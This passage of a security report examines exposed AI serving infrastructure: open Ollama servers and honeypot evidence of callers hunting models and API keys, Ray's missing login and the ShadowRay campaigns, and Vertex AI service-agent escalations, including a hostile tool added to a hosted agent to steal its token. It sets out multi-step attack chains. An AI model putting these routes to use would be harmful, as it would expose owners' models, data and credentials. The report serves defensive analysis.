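For most exposed servers this loss is small, because the weights are already free to download. The most common model families are Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. But Wiz found private models that were not in Ollama's public library, and LeakIX reports fine-tuned models that took months of work. Cisco found rare model names that seemed to belong to custom models, and some of the names were enough to identify the owner.

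### What 309 answers prove

Hou and colleagues tried to measure which operations strangers can use. They first searched FOFA, a search engine for machines and services on the internet, for 15 programs used to run or build on language models. As of 20 April 2025, FOFA listed 320,102 such services, including 155,423 Ollama services.

They then took a random sample of servers for each program and sent them requests without credentials, using the addresses in that program's documentation. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) responded to at least one request. Only 10 of 362 vLLM servers (under 3%) did, and 2 of 381 servers running Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama.

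| Operation on Ollama | Servers that responded | Share of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| List stored models | 289 | 75.3% |
| Download a model (pull) | 256 | 66.7% |
| Complete a text or chat | 220 | 57.3% |
| Upload a model (push) | 208 | 54.2% |
| Delete a model | 109 | 28.4% |
| Copy a model | 80 | 20.8% |
| Show a model's details | 36 | 9.4% |
| Create a model | 33 | 8.6% |
| Report Ollama's version | 9 | 2.3% |

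Hou and colleagues count responses to deletion requests, but they also state that all their requests were read-only and non-destructive, which a successful deletion would not be. Presumably they sent something that could not succeed, such as a request without a valid model name, and counted the server's reply. Such a reply would prove that the request reached Ollama without a login, but not that a model could have been deleted, although insecurestack's test makes that likely.

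The low figures are not reliable evidence of safety either. Hou and colleagues attribute the rates for deletion and copying to partial lockdowns, and say the rate for version numbers probably reflects hardening. But twelve times as many servers allowed deletion as revealed their version number, and it is hard to see why operators would hide a nearly harmless version number and leave deletion open. Differences in how the researchers formed each request, or in which replies they counted, seem a better explanation. A server that lists its models for a stranger should be presumed to accept the other operations too, unless a proxy filters them.

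The paper also gives two rates for listing models, 75.26% in the results by operation and 70.57% in the discussion of risks. In the sample of 384 servers, these rates correspond to 289 and 271 servers, and Hou and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have applied a stricter test the second time, counting only replies that disclosed something. Their figures for text generation also fall, from 57% to about 45%. At either rate for listing models, a stranger could find out which models most of the sampled servers held.

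### How many servers are there?

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 300,000. Much of the spread comes from counting different things.

The largest study with a clear method is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project with the scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded a cumulative total of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

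SentinelLABS's scans produced 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. The core hosts average around 240 observations each, so the scans seem to have recorded each reachable host about once a day. If so, roughly 25,000 Ollama servers were open on an ordinary day, one-seventh of the headline figure.

Cumulative totals also change the apparent mix of owners. By one classification, 56% of SentinelLABS's hosts (32% by another) were on the networks of telephone and broadband companies, which suggests home computers. Home internet addresses often change, so one computer may be counted several times. SentinelLABS notes that the always-on hosts behave more like cloud services. LeakIX, which counted servers at one moment in February 2026, found a third of them at four hosting companies, including AWS and Germany's Hetzner.

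| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | June 2024 | scan | over 1,000 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | search of the FOFA index | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | search of the Shodan index | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days to late 2025 | repeated scans, cumulative | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | own scan, servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | search of the Shodan index | over 25,000 |
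| Cyera | May 2026 | not stated | about 300,000 |

Shodan, like FOFA, is a search engine for machines on the internet. The two Shodan counts seem to show a 22-fold rise in seven months. insecurestack says that Shodan's better recognition of Ollama explains some of this rise but not all of it, though it may explain most of it. SentinelLABS found a core of 23,000 hosts in scans covering much of 2025, so Cisco's count of 1,139 must have been far too low when Cisco published it. Cisco's tool also found more than 1,000 servers in its first ten minutes and only about a hundred afterwards, which suggests that the search reached a limit rather than that few servers were left to find.

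The figures from LeakIX (12,269), insecurestack (25,000) and SentinelLABS (a daily estimate) are reasonably close for results from different scanners. The number of Ollama servers open to the internet at any one time in that period was probably in the low tens of thousands.

Hou and colleagues' count doesn't fit the daily estimate. If 80% of their 155,423 servers responded, roughly 125,000 were running in April 2025, five times that estimate. This may be partly because FOFA lists entries, and one machine can have many. Their full collection includes 6,206 entries for AI services under a single domain name, all on two internet addresses. They also mention just over 32,000 services on port 11434 without encryption, which is how Ollama normally communicates. That number would agree well with the other counts, but it would leave some 120,000 Ollama entries unexplained.

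Any such count includes some decoys. Cisco treated a header naming Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, as an extra sign that a machine was running Ollama. But Ollama's server is a Go program, so a machine on port 11434 whose header names Uvicorn is probably running something in front of Ollama or imitating it. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy Ollama server runs on Uvicorn and would have matched Cisco's criterion.

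Cyera doesn't say how it got its figure of 300,000. It could be a cumulative total or the result of an index search, so it is best left out of any comparison.

### Open, but does it work?

A server with an open port may not have a usable model. Cisco sent a trivial question to each of the 1,139 servers in its study, and 214 of them (19%) answered with a working model. Intruder, a security company, sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed at least one model, and 31% answered. The rest may have required a login to use the model, but they could equally have been too slow, short of memory, or decoys.

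insecurestack asked 254 servers in the European Union which models were in memory at that moment, and between 8% and 12% had one loaded. The newsletter describes these as actively serving and the rest as idle but reachable. Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without use, according to its documentation, and loads it again when the next request arrives. The 8–12% is therefore the share that somebody had used in the last few minutes. It shows that these were not all forgotten machines, and it says little about how many a stranger could use.

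Even the servers where Cisco found no model are usable. The management API accepts download requests from anyone, so a caller can make the server download a model and then run it at the owner's expense.

SentinelLABS also warns that 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", which means that a model can write a request to use a tool, for example to search a database. SentinelLABS treats this as the ability to run code and operate other software, which goes too far because the program that sent the prompt normally carries out the request. When a stranger connects directly to Ollama, that program is the stranger's own. The danger is real where an operator has connected the exposed server to private documents or internal tools, but the label alone doesn't show how many operators have done so.

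### What callers are looking for

Evidence about intruders comes mostly from honeypots, decoy servers that record whatever strangers send them. The company GreyNoise captured 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns.

The larger one began on 28 December. In eleven days, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions, 88% of all sessions in the data, and tried the names of more than 73 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ollama doesn't hold the weights of those commercial models. GreyNoise concludes that the callers were looking for misconfigured proxies, machines that forward requests to a paid service using their owner's key. A stranger who finds one can use the paid model without seeing the key.

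The questions were deliberately unremarkable. The most frequent was "hi", and another asked how many states the United States has. From an answer to either, the caller learns that a model is there, and sometimes which one. GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional group because the same two addresses had been used to exploit more than 200 known flaws.

In the smaller campaign, callers tried to make the decoys connect to outside machines, partly through Ollama's model-download operation. GreyNoise thinks the callers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard testing service to confirm their results. Reports that describe all 91,403 as attacks therefore include many greetings and some activity that was probably research.

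Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in the logs of another honeypot in January. Stevens thought the callers were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit, which fits GreyNoise's data well.

In the more recent InferD study, Hammouchi and Lenzini built decoys of Ollama, vLLM and a dozen other AI services. The decoys return prepared answers and never run a model or anything a caller submits. They ran on one unadvertised server for eight weeks between May and July 2026, and the first callers arrived within hours. In total, 2,342 addresses sent 24,192 requests, and 71% of the addresses sent only one. Nearly two-thirds of the requests were for the list of models or the front page. Many of the callers were well-known scanning services, the kind of company that produces the counts above.

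Callers to the Ollama decoy mostly asked for Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models small enough to run on a home graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini suggest that the callers wanted cheap computing capacity, but caution that a decoy imitating Ollama attracts people who expect small models. Because they had only one server and eight weeks of data, they make no claims about intruders in general.

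The most serious finding came from a decoy of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many commercial AI services and so tends to hold keys for all of them. Three addresses sent the decoy 601 requests containing a program that searches a machine for cloud credentials and AI keys. The program would have returned what it found in the server's ordinary reply, so a company watching for suspicious outgoing connections would miss it. A second version, which supported more cloud systems, arrived three days after the first, so someone was still developing it. LiteLLM is separate software from Ollama, but the attack follows similar steps. A stranger reaches an open port, the server runs the stranger's code under its own identity, and that identity can read the keys.

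There is some evidence that this access is sold. The security blog HackingPassion describes sellers who offer the use of hijacked AI servers for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. It also cites the security company Pillar, which tracked 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, although the blog's own rate of 972 a day for 40 days would give almost 39,000. The blog is a second-hand source, and its account is better evidence that resale happens than of how much occurs.

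None of these studies recorded anyone copying private weights from a real server. The decoys could hardly have recorded this, since InferD's holds no weights. They do show constant searching for models to use and keys to steal. The owner of an Ollama server may notice other people using its models only as a slow machine or a larger bill.

### Flaws that need no password

Without a login, anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can exploit any flaw in how it handles requests. A flaw Wiz reported in May 2024 let a caller overwrite files on the server and, in the container version, run code as root. Ollama's developers committed a fix within about four hours and released it three days later. In February 2026, LeakIX estimated that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 exposed servers it had found were still running a vulnerable version.

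In 2026, Cyera discovered CVE-2026-7482, a vulnerability that let any caller make Ollama copy parts of its working memory into a model file and push the file to another machine. This could disclose other users' prompts, system prompts and API keys, so an exposed server could leak confidential conversations and give attackers access to unrelated services, even if all its models were free to download. Borecraft recommends upgrading to version 0.17.1 or later, which fixes the vulnerability.

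## Ray and other serving software that expects a private network

Ray's developers, like Ollama's, left it to whoever runs the server to add a login, and Ray runs any code its callers send.

Ray is open-source software that spreads work across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train, fine-tune and serve models, often because a model doesn't fit in one machine's memory. One machine, the head node, runs a web dashboard and accepts jobs, both on port 8265. A job is a program, and Ray doesn't check what it does. According to Ray's security guide, Ray would run a job that installs an intruder's tools just as it would run a training experiment. Until November 2025 Ray had no login, so restricting network access was the only way to keep strangers out.

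### From an open port to the weights

Suppose Acme sets up a Ray cluster to fine-tune its released models. The machines run under a new role, `ray-role`, which can read `production/`. If the cluster has no login, a caller gets from the port to the weights in four steps:

1. The firewalls let the caller connect to port 8265 on the head node.
2. Ray accepts a job from any caller.
3. The job runs on the cluster's machines and has whatever access they have.
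4. `ray-role` can read `production/`, so the job can too.

MulVAL would need one new rule to derive step 3:

```
execCode(P, Node, rayUser) :-
    netAccess(P, Head, tcp, 8265),
    rayCluster(Cluster, Head, Node),
    noLogin(Cluster).
```

The rule has no `vulExists` condition, because the caller uses Ray as its developers intended. It also applies to every machine in the cluster, since Ray will place a job on any of them.

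Ray doesn't protect its legitimate users from one another either. It has no access controls for developers who share a cluster, and it doesn't isolate their jobs. According to the security guide, companies that need such separation should run several clusters.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that develops it. Each received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login, which Anyscale denied was a flaw.

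Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's security boundary has to be outside the cluster because Ray exists to run code for its callers. One bug that Anyscale fixed let a malformed request run code on the dashboard, but anyone able to send that request could have submitted the code as a job instead. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared that users would trust the login and stop isolating their clusters. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised a login in a future release as an extra layer of security.

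Bishop Fox (2023), one of the teams that had reported the missing login, similarly advised users to put clusters on isolated networks and control access by other means. The disagreement was mainly about what happens when users don't follow this advice.

Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, argued that many users did not know they needed to run Ray on a private network. The industry experts it consulted had not heard of Ray's job interface. The CVE catalogue marked the entry "disputed", which does not indicate who is right, but many scanners skip entries with that label. Google's database of open-source flaws omitted the entry. A company could therefore install every recommended update, act on every scanner warning, and still run an open cluster.

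Oligo Security also objected that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on 0.0.0.0. This is weaker evidence, because other pods couldn't reach a dashboard that listened only on 127.0.0.1.

Anyscale's argument shows that a login can't replace isolation, but not that users are safer without a login. What happened to exposed clusters suggests that they weren't safer.

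### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo Security named both the flaw and the attacks on it ShadowRay. It disclosed the first campaign on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign by different attackers.

| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 26 March 2024 | 18 November 2025 |
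| Earliest sign | 5 September 2023 | possibly September 2024 |
| Servers open to the internet | thousands | more than 230,000 |
| Known victims | hundreds of clusters | no total; one cluster had over 1,000 machines |
| Taken | password hashes, computing time | database credentials, computing time |
| Within the intruders' reach | production models, keys for AI and cloud services | model weights, source code, users' data |

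The earliest sign of the first campaign is a record of an intruder's remote session on a Ray cluster, from before the flaw was publicly disclosed. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also dates the campaign from September 2023, but its date comes from Oligo and so isn't independent confirmation.

Most of the intruders wanted computing time to mine cryptocurrency. In 2024, Oligo Security valued the computing power they might have controlled at almost a billion dollars. The estimate seems to be based on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for a single machine, so it reflects the cost of renting the hardware rather than the victims' losses. In the second campaign, the intruders used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster, then used the captured clusters to look for more. They tried to keep their processor use to about 60%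 to avoid notice. They also shut down rival groups' mining programs.

The 230,000 figure is a count of exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and Lumelsky and Elbaz note that some were honeypots. It comes from Shodan, so it has the same weaknesses as the Ollama counts. The size of the increase is also unclear. Lumelsky and Elbaz call it tenfold in one caption, but growth from a few thousand servers to 230,000 would be much greater.

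Neither report documents the theft of a model. Lumelsky and Elbaz found weights on some of the compromised machines and wrote that attackers could steal them. One server had also mounted a network file share containing a 240-gigabyte archive of the company's source code, models and datasets. (According to the caption, the archive would expand to petabytes, which would require compression of several thousand to one.) MulVAL's NFS rule covers access through a mounted share like this. The lack of an observed theft is only mildly reassuring, because a miner that runs for weeks is much easier to notice than a job that reads one file.

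Some of the exposed keys also gave access to models outside the cluster. They included tokens that let the holder add or overwrite models on Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models. Closing port 8265 afterwards would not have stopped anyone from using a stolen token.

### Two years to a login

Anyscale announced a login for Ray on 21 November 2025, three days after the second report, and released it in Ray 2.52.0 the following week. The login was off by default, as *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) later made clear. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) had described it as "opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on by default.

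The dispute then moved to whether Ray's login should be off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats this default as a new flaw, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the US government's record of the original flaw, still marks that flaw as disputed and says users of version 2.52.0 or later can turn on the login.

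Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turned the login on by default for local clusters. When a script starts a cluster on its own machine, Ray now creates a token, a secret string that callers must send. When an operator starts a head node by hand, the login is on only if a token already exists. Otherwise, according to Ray's documentation, the head node starts without a login and logs a warning. Version 2.61 will turn the login on for every cluster, and a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has explicitly turned the login off. In late November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, was still 2.60.1.

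Older versions will probably stay in use for some time. The eight most downloaded versions over a recent quarter ranged from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0 and accounted for more than half of all downloads, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*. All eight have the login, but it is off by default. These figures are only a rough guide to what companies run, because they include automated downloads and much of the quarter came before 2.59 was released.

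The token is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can run code on the cluster. Everyone on a cluster shares the same token, and it never expires, so removing one person's access means restarting the cluster with a new token. Ray sends the token unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption. On Kubernetes, according to Ray's documentation, administrators can instead grant named users the `ray:write` permission. This makes it easier to remove one person's access.

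### Web pages that could reach a laptop

Ray can be open to strangers even when it accepts connections only from its own machine. CVE-2025-62593, which Anyscale fixed in version 2.52.0, gave a web page access to Ray on a developer's laptop:

1. The developer's browser could connect to Ray, because both ran on the laptop.
2. A malicious page, or an advertisement on an ordinary one, could run a script in the browser.
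3. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers, but it recognised them by a header that scripts in Firefox and Safari can change. The attacker also had to make the browser treat the page and Ray as one site.
4. Ray then ran the script's job with the access that Ray had on the laptop.

On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam points out that a token blocks the attack even if the page reaches Ray, because the page can't read the token.

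According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27482*, the replacement check in Ray up to version 2.53.0 blocked browser requests that create or change something but not requests to delete, so a web page could delete jobs or shut down a served model. Version 2.54.0 fixed this.

The browser is a confused deputy here. A network checker would probably miss this attack because the only connection to Ray is from the laptop to itself, which every firewall allows. MulVAL would need another rule, that the author of a web page can send requests from any visitor's machine.

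### How other servers compare

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that so many AI servers are open to the internet because of how they are designed, as well as carelessness. Their developers often assume a trusted network and leave operators to provide it, so servers are predictably exposed when operators don't. Servers differ in how much protection they offer when this assumption fails.

| Server | Is there a login? | What the key protects | What remains open, or depends on the operator |
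|---|---|---|---|
| Ray 2.60 | yes, on by default only for local clusters | all external interfaces and internal traffic | everything, on a head node started without a token |
| Ray 2.61 (planned) | yes, on for every cluster | the same | usage metrics, if the operator exempts them |
| vLLM | optional | addresses with certain prefixes, chiefly `/v1` | other addresses, including some that replace the model's weights |
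| Triton | optional shared secret | the categories of request that the operator chooses | all other categories |
| TorchServe | yes, on by default | predictions and management, with separate keys | security fixes, since the project no longer plans any |
| Ollama | no | – | every operation |

TorchServe has the best default in the table, but its login is easy to turn off by accident. In PyTorch's examples, a setting in either the configuration file or the start-up command turns it off, so an administrator who checks only the file can wrongly conclude that it is on. TorchServe writes its keys to a file in the directory where it starts, and anyone who can read that file can use them.

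Recording only whether a server has a login would misrepresent most of these servers. An access model of vLLM needs a separate fact for each group of addresses. One fact is enough for Ray, because its token gives the holder access to everything.

The bind address also matters, as it does with Ollama. Oligo Security wrote in 2024 that Ray's dashboard always listens on 0.0.0.0, but Saglam treats that address as a setting users should look for in their configuration files and container images, and remove where they don't need it. Oligo was discussing ready-made deployment templates, so its statement may apply only to those. An analyst should record the address each server actually uses.

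### Writing "the network is private" as a property

The requirement that Ray's network be private appears in Ray's documentation but in none of Acme's configuration files, so a checker won't find it. Tiros could prove that no packet from the internet reaches port 8000 on the model server, and that proof would stay correct even after someone opened port 8265 on the Ray cluster to the internet. Detecting that exposure requires a separate query about port 8265, which someone has to think to write.

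They also have to decide what "private" means. Suppose Acme's firewall blocks the internet from port 8265 but admits the research notebook, because researchers need to submit jobs. Acme could check either of these properties:

```
A:  ¬netAccess(internet, rayHead, tcp, 8265)

B:  canSubmit(P, Cluster) ∧ runsAs(Cluster, Role) ∧ mayRead(Role, Folder)
        → intended(P, Folder)
```

Property *A* holds. Property *B* requires that Acme intends everyone who can submit a job to have read access to every folder the cluster can read. A checker would find a counterexample in which *P* is the notebook's user and *Folder* is `production/`. Acme's Deny on `notebook-role` doesn't block this access, because the job reads the weights under `ray-role`.

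*B* is closer to what Ray's developers assume. Saglam warns that every machine and service inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. Turning on Ray's login wouldn't fix *B*, because the researchers would need the token to do their jobs. Acme could instead give them a separate cluster whose role can read only `candidates/`, and let only the staff who fine-tune released models use the original cluster.

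Existing tools mostly address *A*. Anyscale offers a script that lists the ports Ray uses and can have an outside server try to connect to them. The company warns that it can't know how each network is set up, which limits what a clean result proves. Because the test comes from outside, Acme would also learn nothing from it about the notebook. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a platform for machine learning on Kubernetes, goes further by automatically applying network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster a customer creates. Customers then don't have to remember *A*, but Acme would still have to write *B* itself, because only Acme knows which researchers should be able to read which weights.

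## What a deployed model's identity could read in Vertex AI

Acme created `ray-role` itself, so an administrator can at least look up what a Ray job may read. On a managed machine-learning service, the provider often creates the identity, and the customer may not know it exists. Vertex AI, Google's service for training and serving models, works this way. Google's documentation now calls it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found several ways for people with few permissions to use these identities, some of which let them reach other teams' models.

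### Whose permissions does a job use?

A Google Cloud project holds a customer's resources and the permissions on them, much like an AWS account. When a customer trains or deploys a model, Vertex AI runs the work in a tenant project, which Google owns and dedicates to that customer's project. The work usually needs files from the customer's project, so Google provides an identity, called a service agent, that can act on the customer's resources.

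According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a training job or served model acts with the permissions of its own identity, not those of the person who created it. If Acme moved to Vertex AI, a researcher who can't read `production/` could therefore start a job under an identity that can. The service agent would be a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's essay. On SageMaker, a user needs the PassRole permission to run a job under such an identity, but Vertex AI attaches its default identity without the user naming one.

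A program on a cloud machine can request a token that proves the machine's identity by calling the metadata service at a local address. The token is a bearer credential, so the program can also send it to someone outside, who then has the same access until it expires.

The researchers' findings involve three default identities:

| Identity | What runs under it by default |
|---|---|
| Custom Code Service Agent | training jobs and Ray clusters |
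| `custom-online-prediction` | containers that serve custom-trained models |
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent | AI agents |

Google doesn't class `custom-online-prediction` as a service agent, but Google manages it too, and customers can't change its permissions.

### A training job with access to every bucket

In November 2024, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed two flaws in Vertex AI (The Hacker News, 2024). Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how they found both in their own test project.

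The first flaw involved custom jobs, which let customers run their own code to train or tune a model:

1. A user with the permission `aiplatform.customJobs.create` may start a job and choose the code it runs.
2. Vertex AI runs the code in a tenant project under the Custom Code Service Agent.
3. The code can obtain that agent's token from the metadata service.
4. The agent can read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. It can also read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large datasets.

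The user needed no permission on any bucket. An Acme researcher could have copied the released weights this way, or replaced them with a model that contained code. The agent's token also let the researchers download container images from Google's internal repositories, which their own account could not do. They couldn't tell how far this access went, because Google sets permissions separately for each repository.

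### A deployed model that could copy the others

The second flaw gave access to an attacker who had no account with the victim. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker publishes a malicious model on a public site, and an employee of the victim deploys it. A Vertex AI model can include a file that names the container image to run, so the researchers exported an ordinary model, substituted an image containing their own code, and deployed the result.

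The code ran as `custom-online-prediction`, whose permissions in the tenant project were read-only. Google's systems blocked the researchers when they tried to create, delete or change things, or to run commands in other containers. But the identity could list the project's three Kubernetes clusters and the pods in them, including pods that served other teams' models. The pod descriptions gave the location of each container image, and the researchers could download the images with the identity's token, without starting a new container.

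They then listed the tenant project's storage buckets and found that the identity could also read the files of every deployed model. A number in each bucket's path matched a deployed model in their own project, so they could tell which model they had copied.

Some of the files were adapters for fine-tuned language models. Customers can't export these models through Google's web console, but that restriction didn't cover the copy of the adapter that Vertex AI had put in a bucket. A different rule controlled who could read that copy.

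Read-only access did not protect the model from being copied, because copying only requires reading. Preventing an identity from damaging data is useful for a database that must stay correct. But when model weights must stay secret, read access is the permission that matters most.

The researchers reached other teams' models but not other companies', because the tenant project served a single customer project. An adapter is only part of a language model, so a thief would also need the base model it modifies. Unit 42 warns that adapters may reveal sensitive information from the training data, but didn't try to recover any.

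### The chain as rules

Three rules in MulVAL's notation describe this path. The last is the rule used to find the path through Acme's `serving-role`, with a bucket in place of a folder.

```
runsCode(P, Endpoint) :-
    suppliedCode(P, Model),
    deployedTo(Model, Endpoint).

actsAs(P, Identity) :-
    runsCode(P, Endpoint),
    runsAs(Endpoint, Identity).

modelAccess(P, Model, read) :-
    actsAs(P, Identity),
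    mayRead(Identity, Bucket),
    storedIn(Model, Bucket).
```

Suppose Acme deploys a stranger's model, `candidate`, in the same project as its own fraud detector. Five facts are enough to derive `modelAccess(stranger, fraudModel, read)`:

| Fact | Where a checker could find it |
|---|---|
| `suppliedCode(stranger, candidate)` | the analyst assumes it |
| `deployedTo(candidate, endpoint1)` | Acme's project |
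| `runsAs(endpoint1, onlinePrediction)` | Google's documentation |
| `mayRead(onlinePrediction, tenantBucket)` | the tenant project's policies |
| `storedIn(fraudModel, tenantBucket)` | the tenant project's storage |

The missing fact would have been `mayRead(onlinePrediction, tenantBucket)`. Google owns the tenant project, so a checker that collects policies from Acme's project would miss that fact and report no path. The researchers couldn't read the tenant project's policies even with code running inside the project. They had to query Google's systems one permission at a time to find out what their identity was allowed to do.

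The checker would probably lack the last fact too, because Acme knows about the copy of the fraud detector in its own bucket but not necessarily about the one that Vertex AI makes when it deploys the model. Unlike a stray copy in a researcher's home directory, the Vertex AI copy is stored where an administrator can't search.

### From viewer to root on a Ray cluster

In January 2026, *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber, reported two routes to service agents.

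The first route involved Ray clusters that Vertex AI runs for its customers:

1. A user has the Viewer role for Vertex AI, which includes permission to list the Ray clusters and see their details.
2. Google's console showed this user a link that opened a command line on the cluster's head node, with root privileges.
3. On the head node, the user could obtain the token of the Custom Code Service Agent.
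4. With that token, the user could read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data across the project.

Google Cloud says the Viewer role lets users view resources. The role doesn't include permission to export a model or request a prediction from one. A viewer at Acme could still have overwritten the released weights.

The token gave less access than the agent's role did. The role includes permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have led much further, but a Google token also has *scopes*, a list of the services for which it is valid. A request has to pass both tests:

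```
allowed = (the identity's role permits the action)
          ∧ (the token's scopes cover the service)
```

When Shparaga and Hasson tried to use the permissions over other accounts, the token's scopes blocked them. A checker that read only the role would therefore report some access that the token didn't allow.

### What an AI agent's identity could read

XM Cyber's second route went through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts AI agents. A user with permission to update an agent could add a tool containing hostile code, which ran when anyone's request caused the agent to use that tool. The code could obtain the token of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. That token gave access to users' conversations with agents, the agents' stored memories, and every file in the project's buckets. The attacker needed no storage permissions, because Vertex AI accepted the new code from a public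 bucket in any account.

A user with the Viewer role can use the Ray route but not the second one, which requires permission to update an agent. Shparaga and Hasson present both routes as open to low-privileged users such as viewers. The second route gives a smaller increase in access, because it lets someone who can already change one agent read all the project's files.

Later in the year, Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined the same service agent. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that returned the agent's credentials, then used those credentials to read every bucket in their project. If Acme ran a customer-support agent in the project that holds `acme-models`, that agent's default identity could read the released weights, even though the agent doesn't need them to answer customers' questions.

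The researchers also used the credentials to download restricted container images on Google's side and read deployment files in the tenant project. One of those files named another restricted bucket, but Google's systems blocked access to it.

The token's scopes were very broad. They included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. Unit 42 fairly calls the scopes a structural weakness, but the researchers didn't read anyone's email. By default, the role gave the agent no permission to use those services, and an administrator would first have to grant it.

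### How Google replied

Google treated some of these findings as flaws and others as intended behaviour.

| Finding | Google's reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A job's creator can reach every bucket (2024) | fixed it | Google's documentation describes much the same access |
| A deployed model can copy other models (2024) | fixed it | in 2026, the same identity could still read other deployments' files |
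| A viewer can get root on a Ray cluster (January 2026) | "working as intended", but asked its product team whether to change it | in July 2026, the Viewer role still had both permissions |
| An agent can read every bucket (2026) | revised its documentation and advised customers to supply their own identity | Google changed how customers deploy agents |

SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* and Unit 42 both report that Google fixed the 2024 flaws, but neither explains what Google changed. The Custom Code Service Agent's role still includes reading, writing and deleting files and buckets. The first chain's main result is now documented behaviour, since Google Cloud warns that `aiplatform.customJobs.create` is "highly privileged" and in effect gives editor-level access to services such as storage and BigQuery.

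One reasonable argument for this is that a training job has to read data and write a model, and Google can't know in advance which buckets a customer will use. Anyscale defended Ray's lack of a login in much the same way. If administrators know that permission to create a job amounts to permission to edit the project's files, they can grant it accordingly. But they may miss the warning, which is in the description of a role that Google assigns automatically, within a very long list of permissions.

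The argument is much weaker for viewers. They can't create custom jobs, so Google's warning about that permission doesn't apply to them. An administrator who gives an auditor a role called Viewer can reasonably assume that the auditor can't change anything. Shparaga and Hasson have the stronger case here, even if every component behaved as its designers intended.

The fix for deployed models also seems to have been incomplete. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in how Google's software chose a storage bucket for uploads, which Unit 42 reported to Google in March 2026, sixteen months after publishing ModeLeak. The paper ends with another stolen `custom-online-prediction` token. This token could still read model files from other deployments in the tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported in June. The fixes Unit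 42 lists changed the upload software but not what the identity may read.

Google Cloud says this identity can read the model files that Vertex AI makes available to it, and advises developers not to rely on any other permission. That advice does not guarantee that the identity has no other permissions, and Unit 42 found in a test that it could read more than those files.

All these findings come from companies that sell cloud-security products, and their researchers tested them in environments they controlled. None of the reports describes an intruder using one of these routes against a real customer. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that the agents' identity can't alter Google's production container images, which rules out the worst case, an attack that spreads to every customer.

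### Supplying a different identity

Google's main advice to customers is to replace the default identity with their own service account. A customer creates the account, gives it only the permissions the work needs, and names it when starting a job or deploying a model. Customers can also set one service account for all nodes of a Ray cluster. For agents, according to VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path*, Google's guide now recommends a separate identity for each agent, so an administrator can grant or deny access one agent at a time.

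If Acme deploys `candidate` under an account that can read only `candidates/`, the `runsAs` fact changes. This breaks the chain to the fraud detector, as long as the code can't obtain the default identity in some other way. The new account's permissions are also in Acme's own project, where a checker can read them. That may be as useful as the tighter permissions, because Acme no longer has to trust a description of an identity it can't inspect.

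Google Cloud notes that even with a custom service account, Vertex AI uses its default identity to download container images, and that batch predictions use a service agent to reach storage and BigQuery. Each service also allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project in each region, so a company with hundreds of models in one project and region can't give each model its own.

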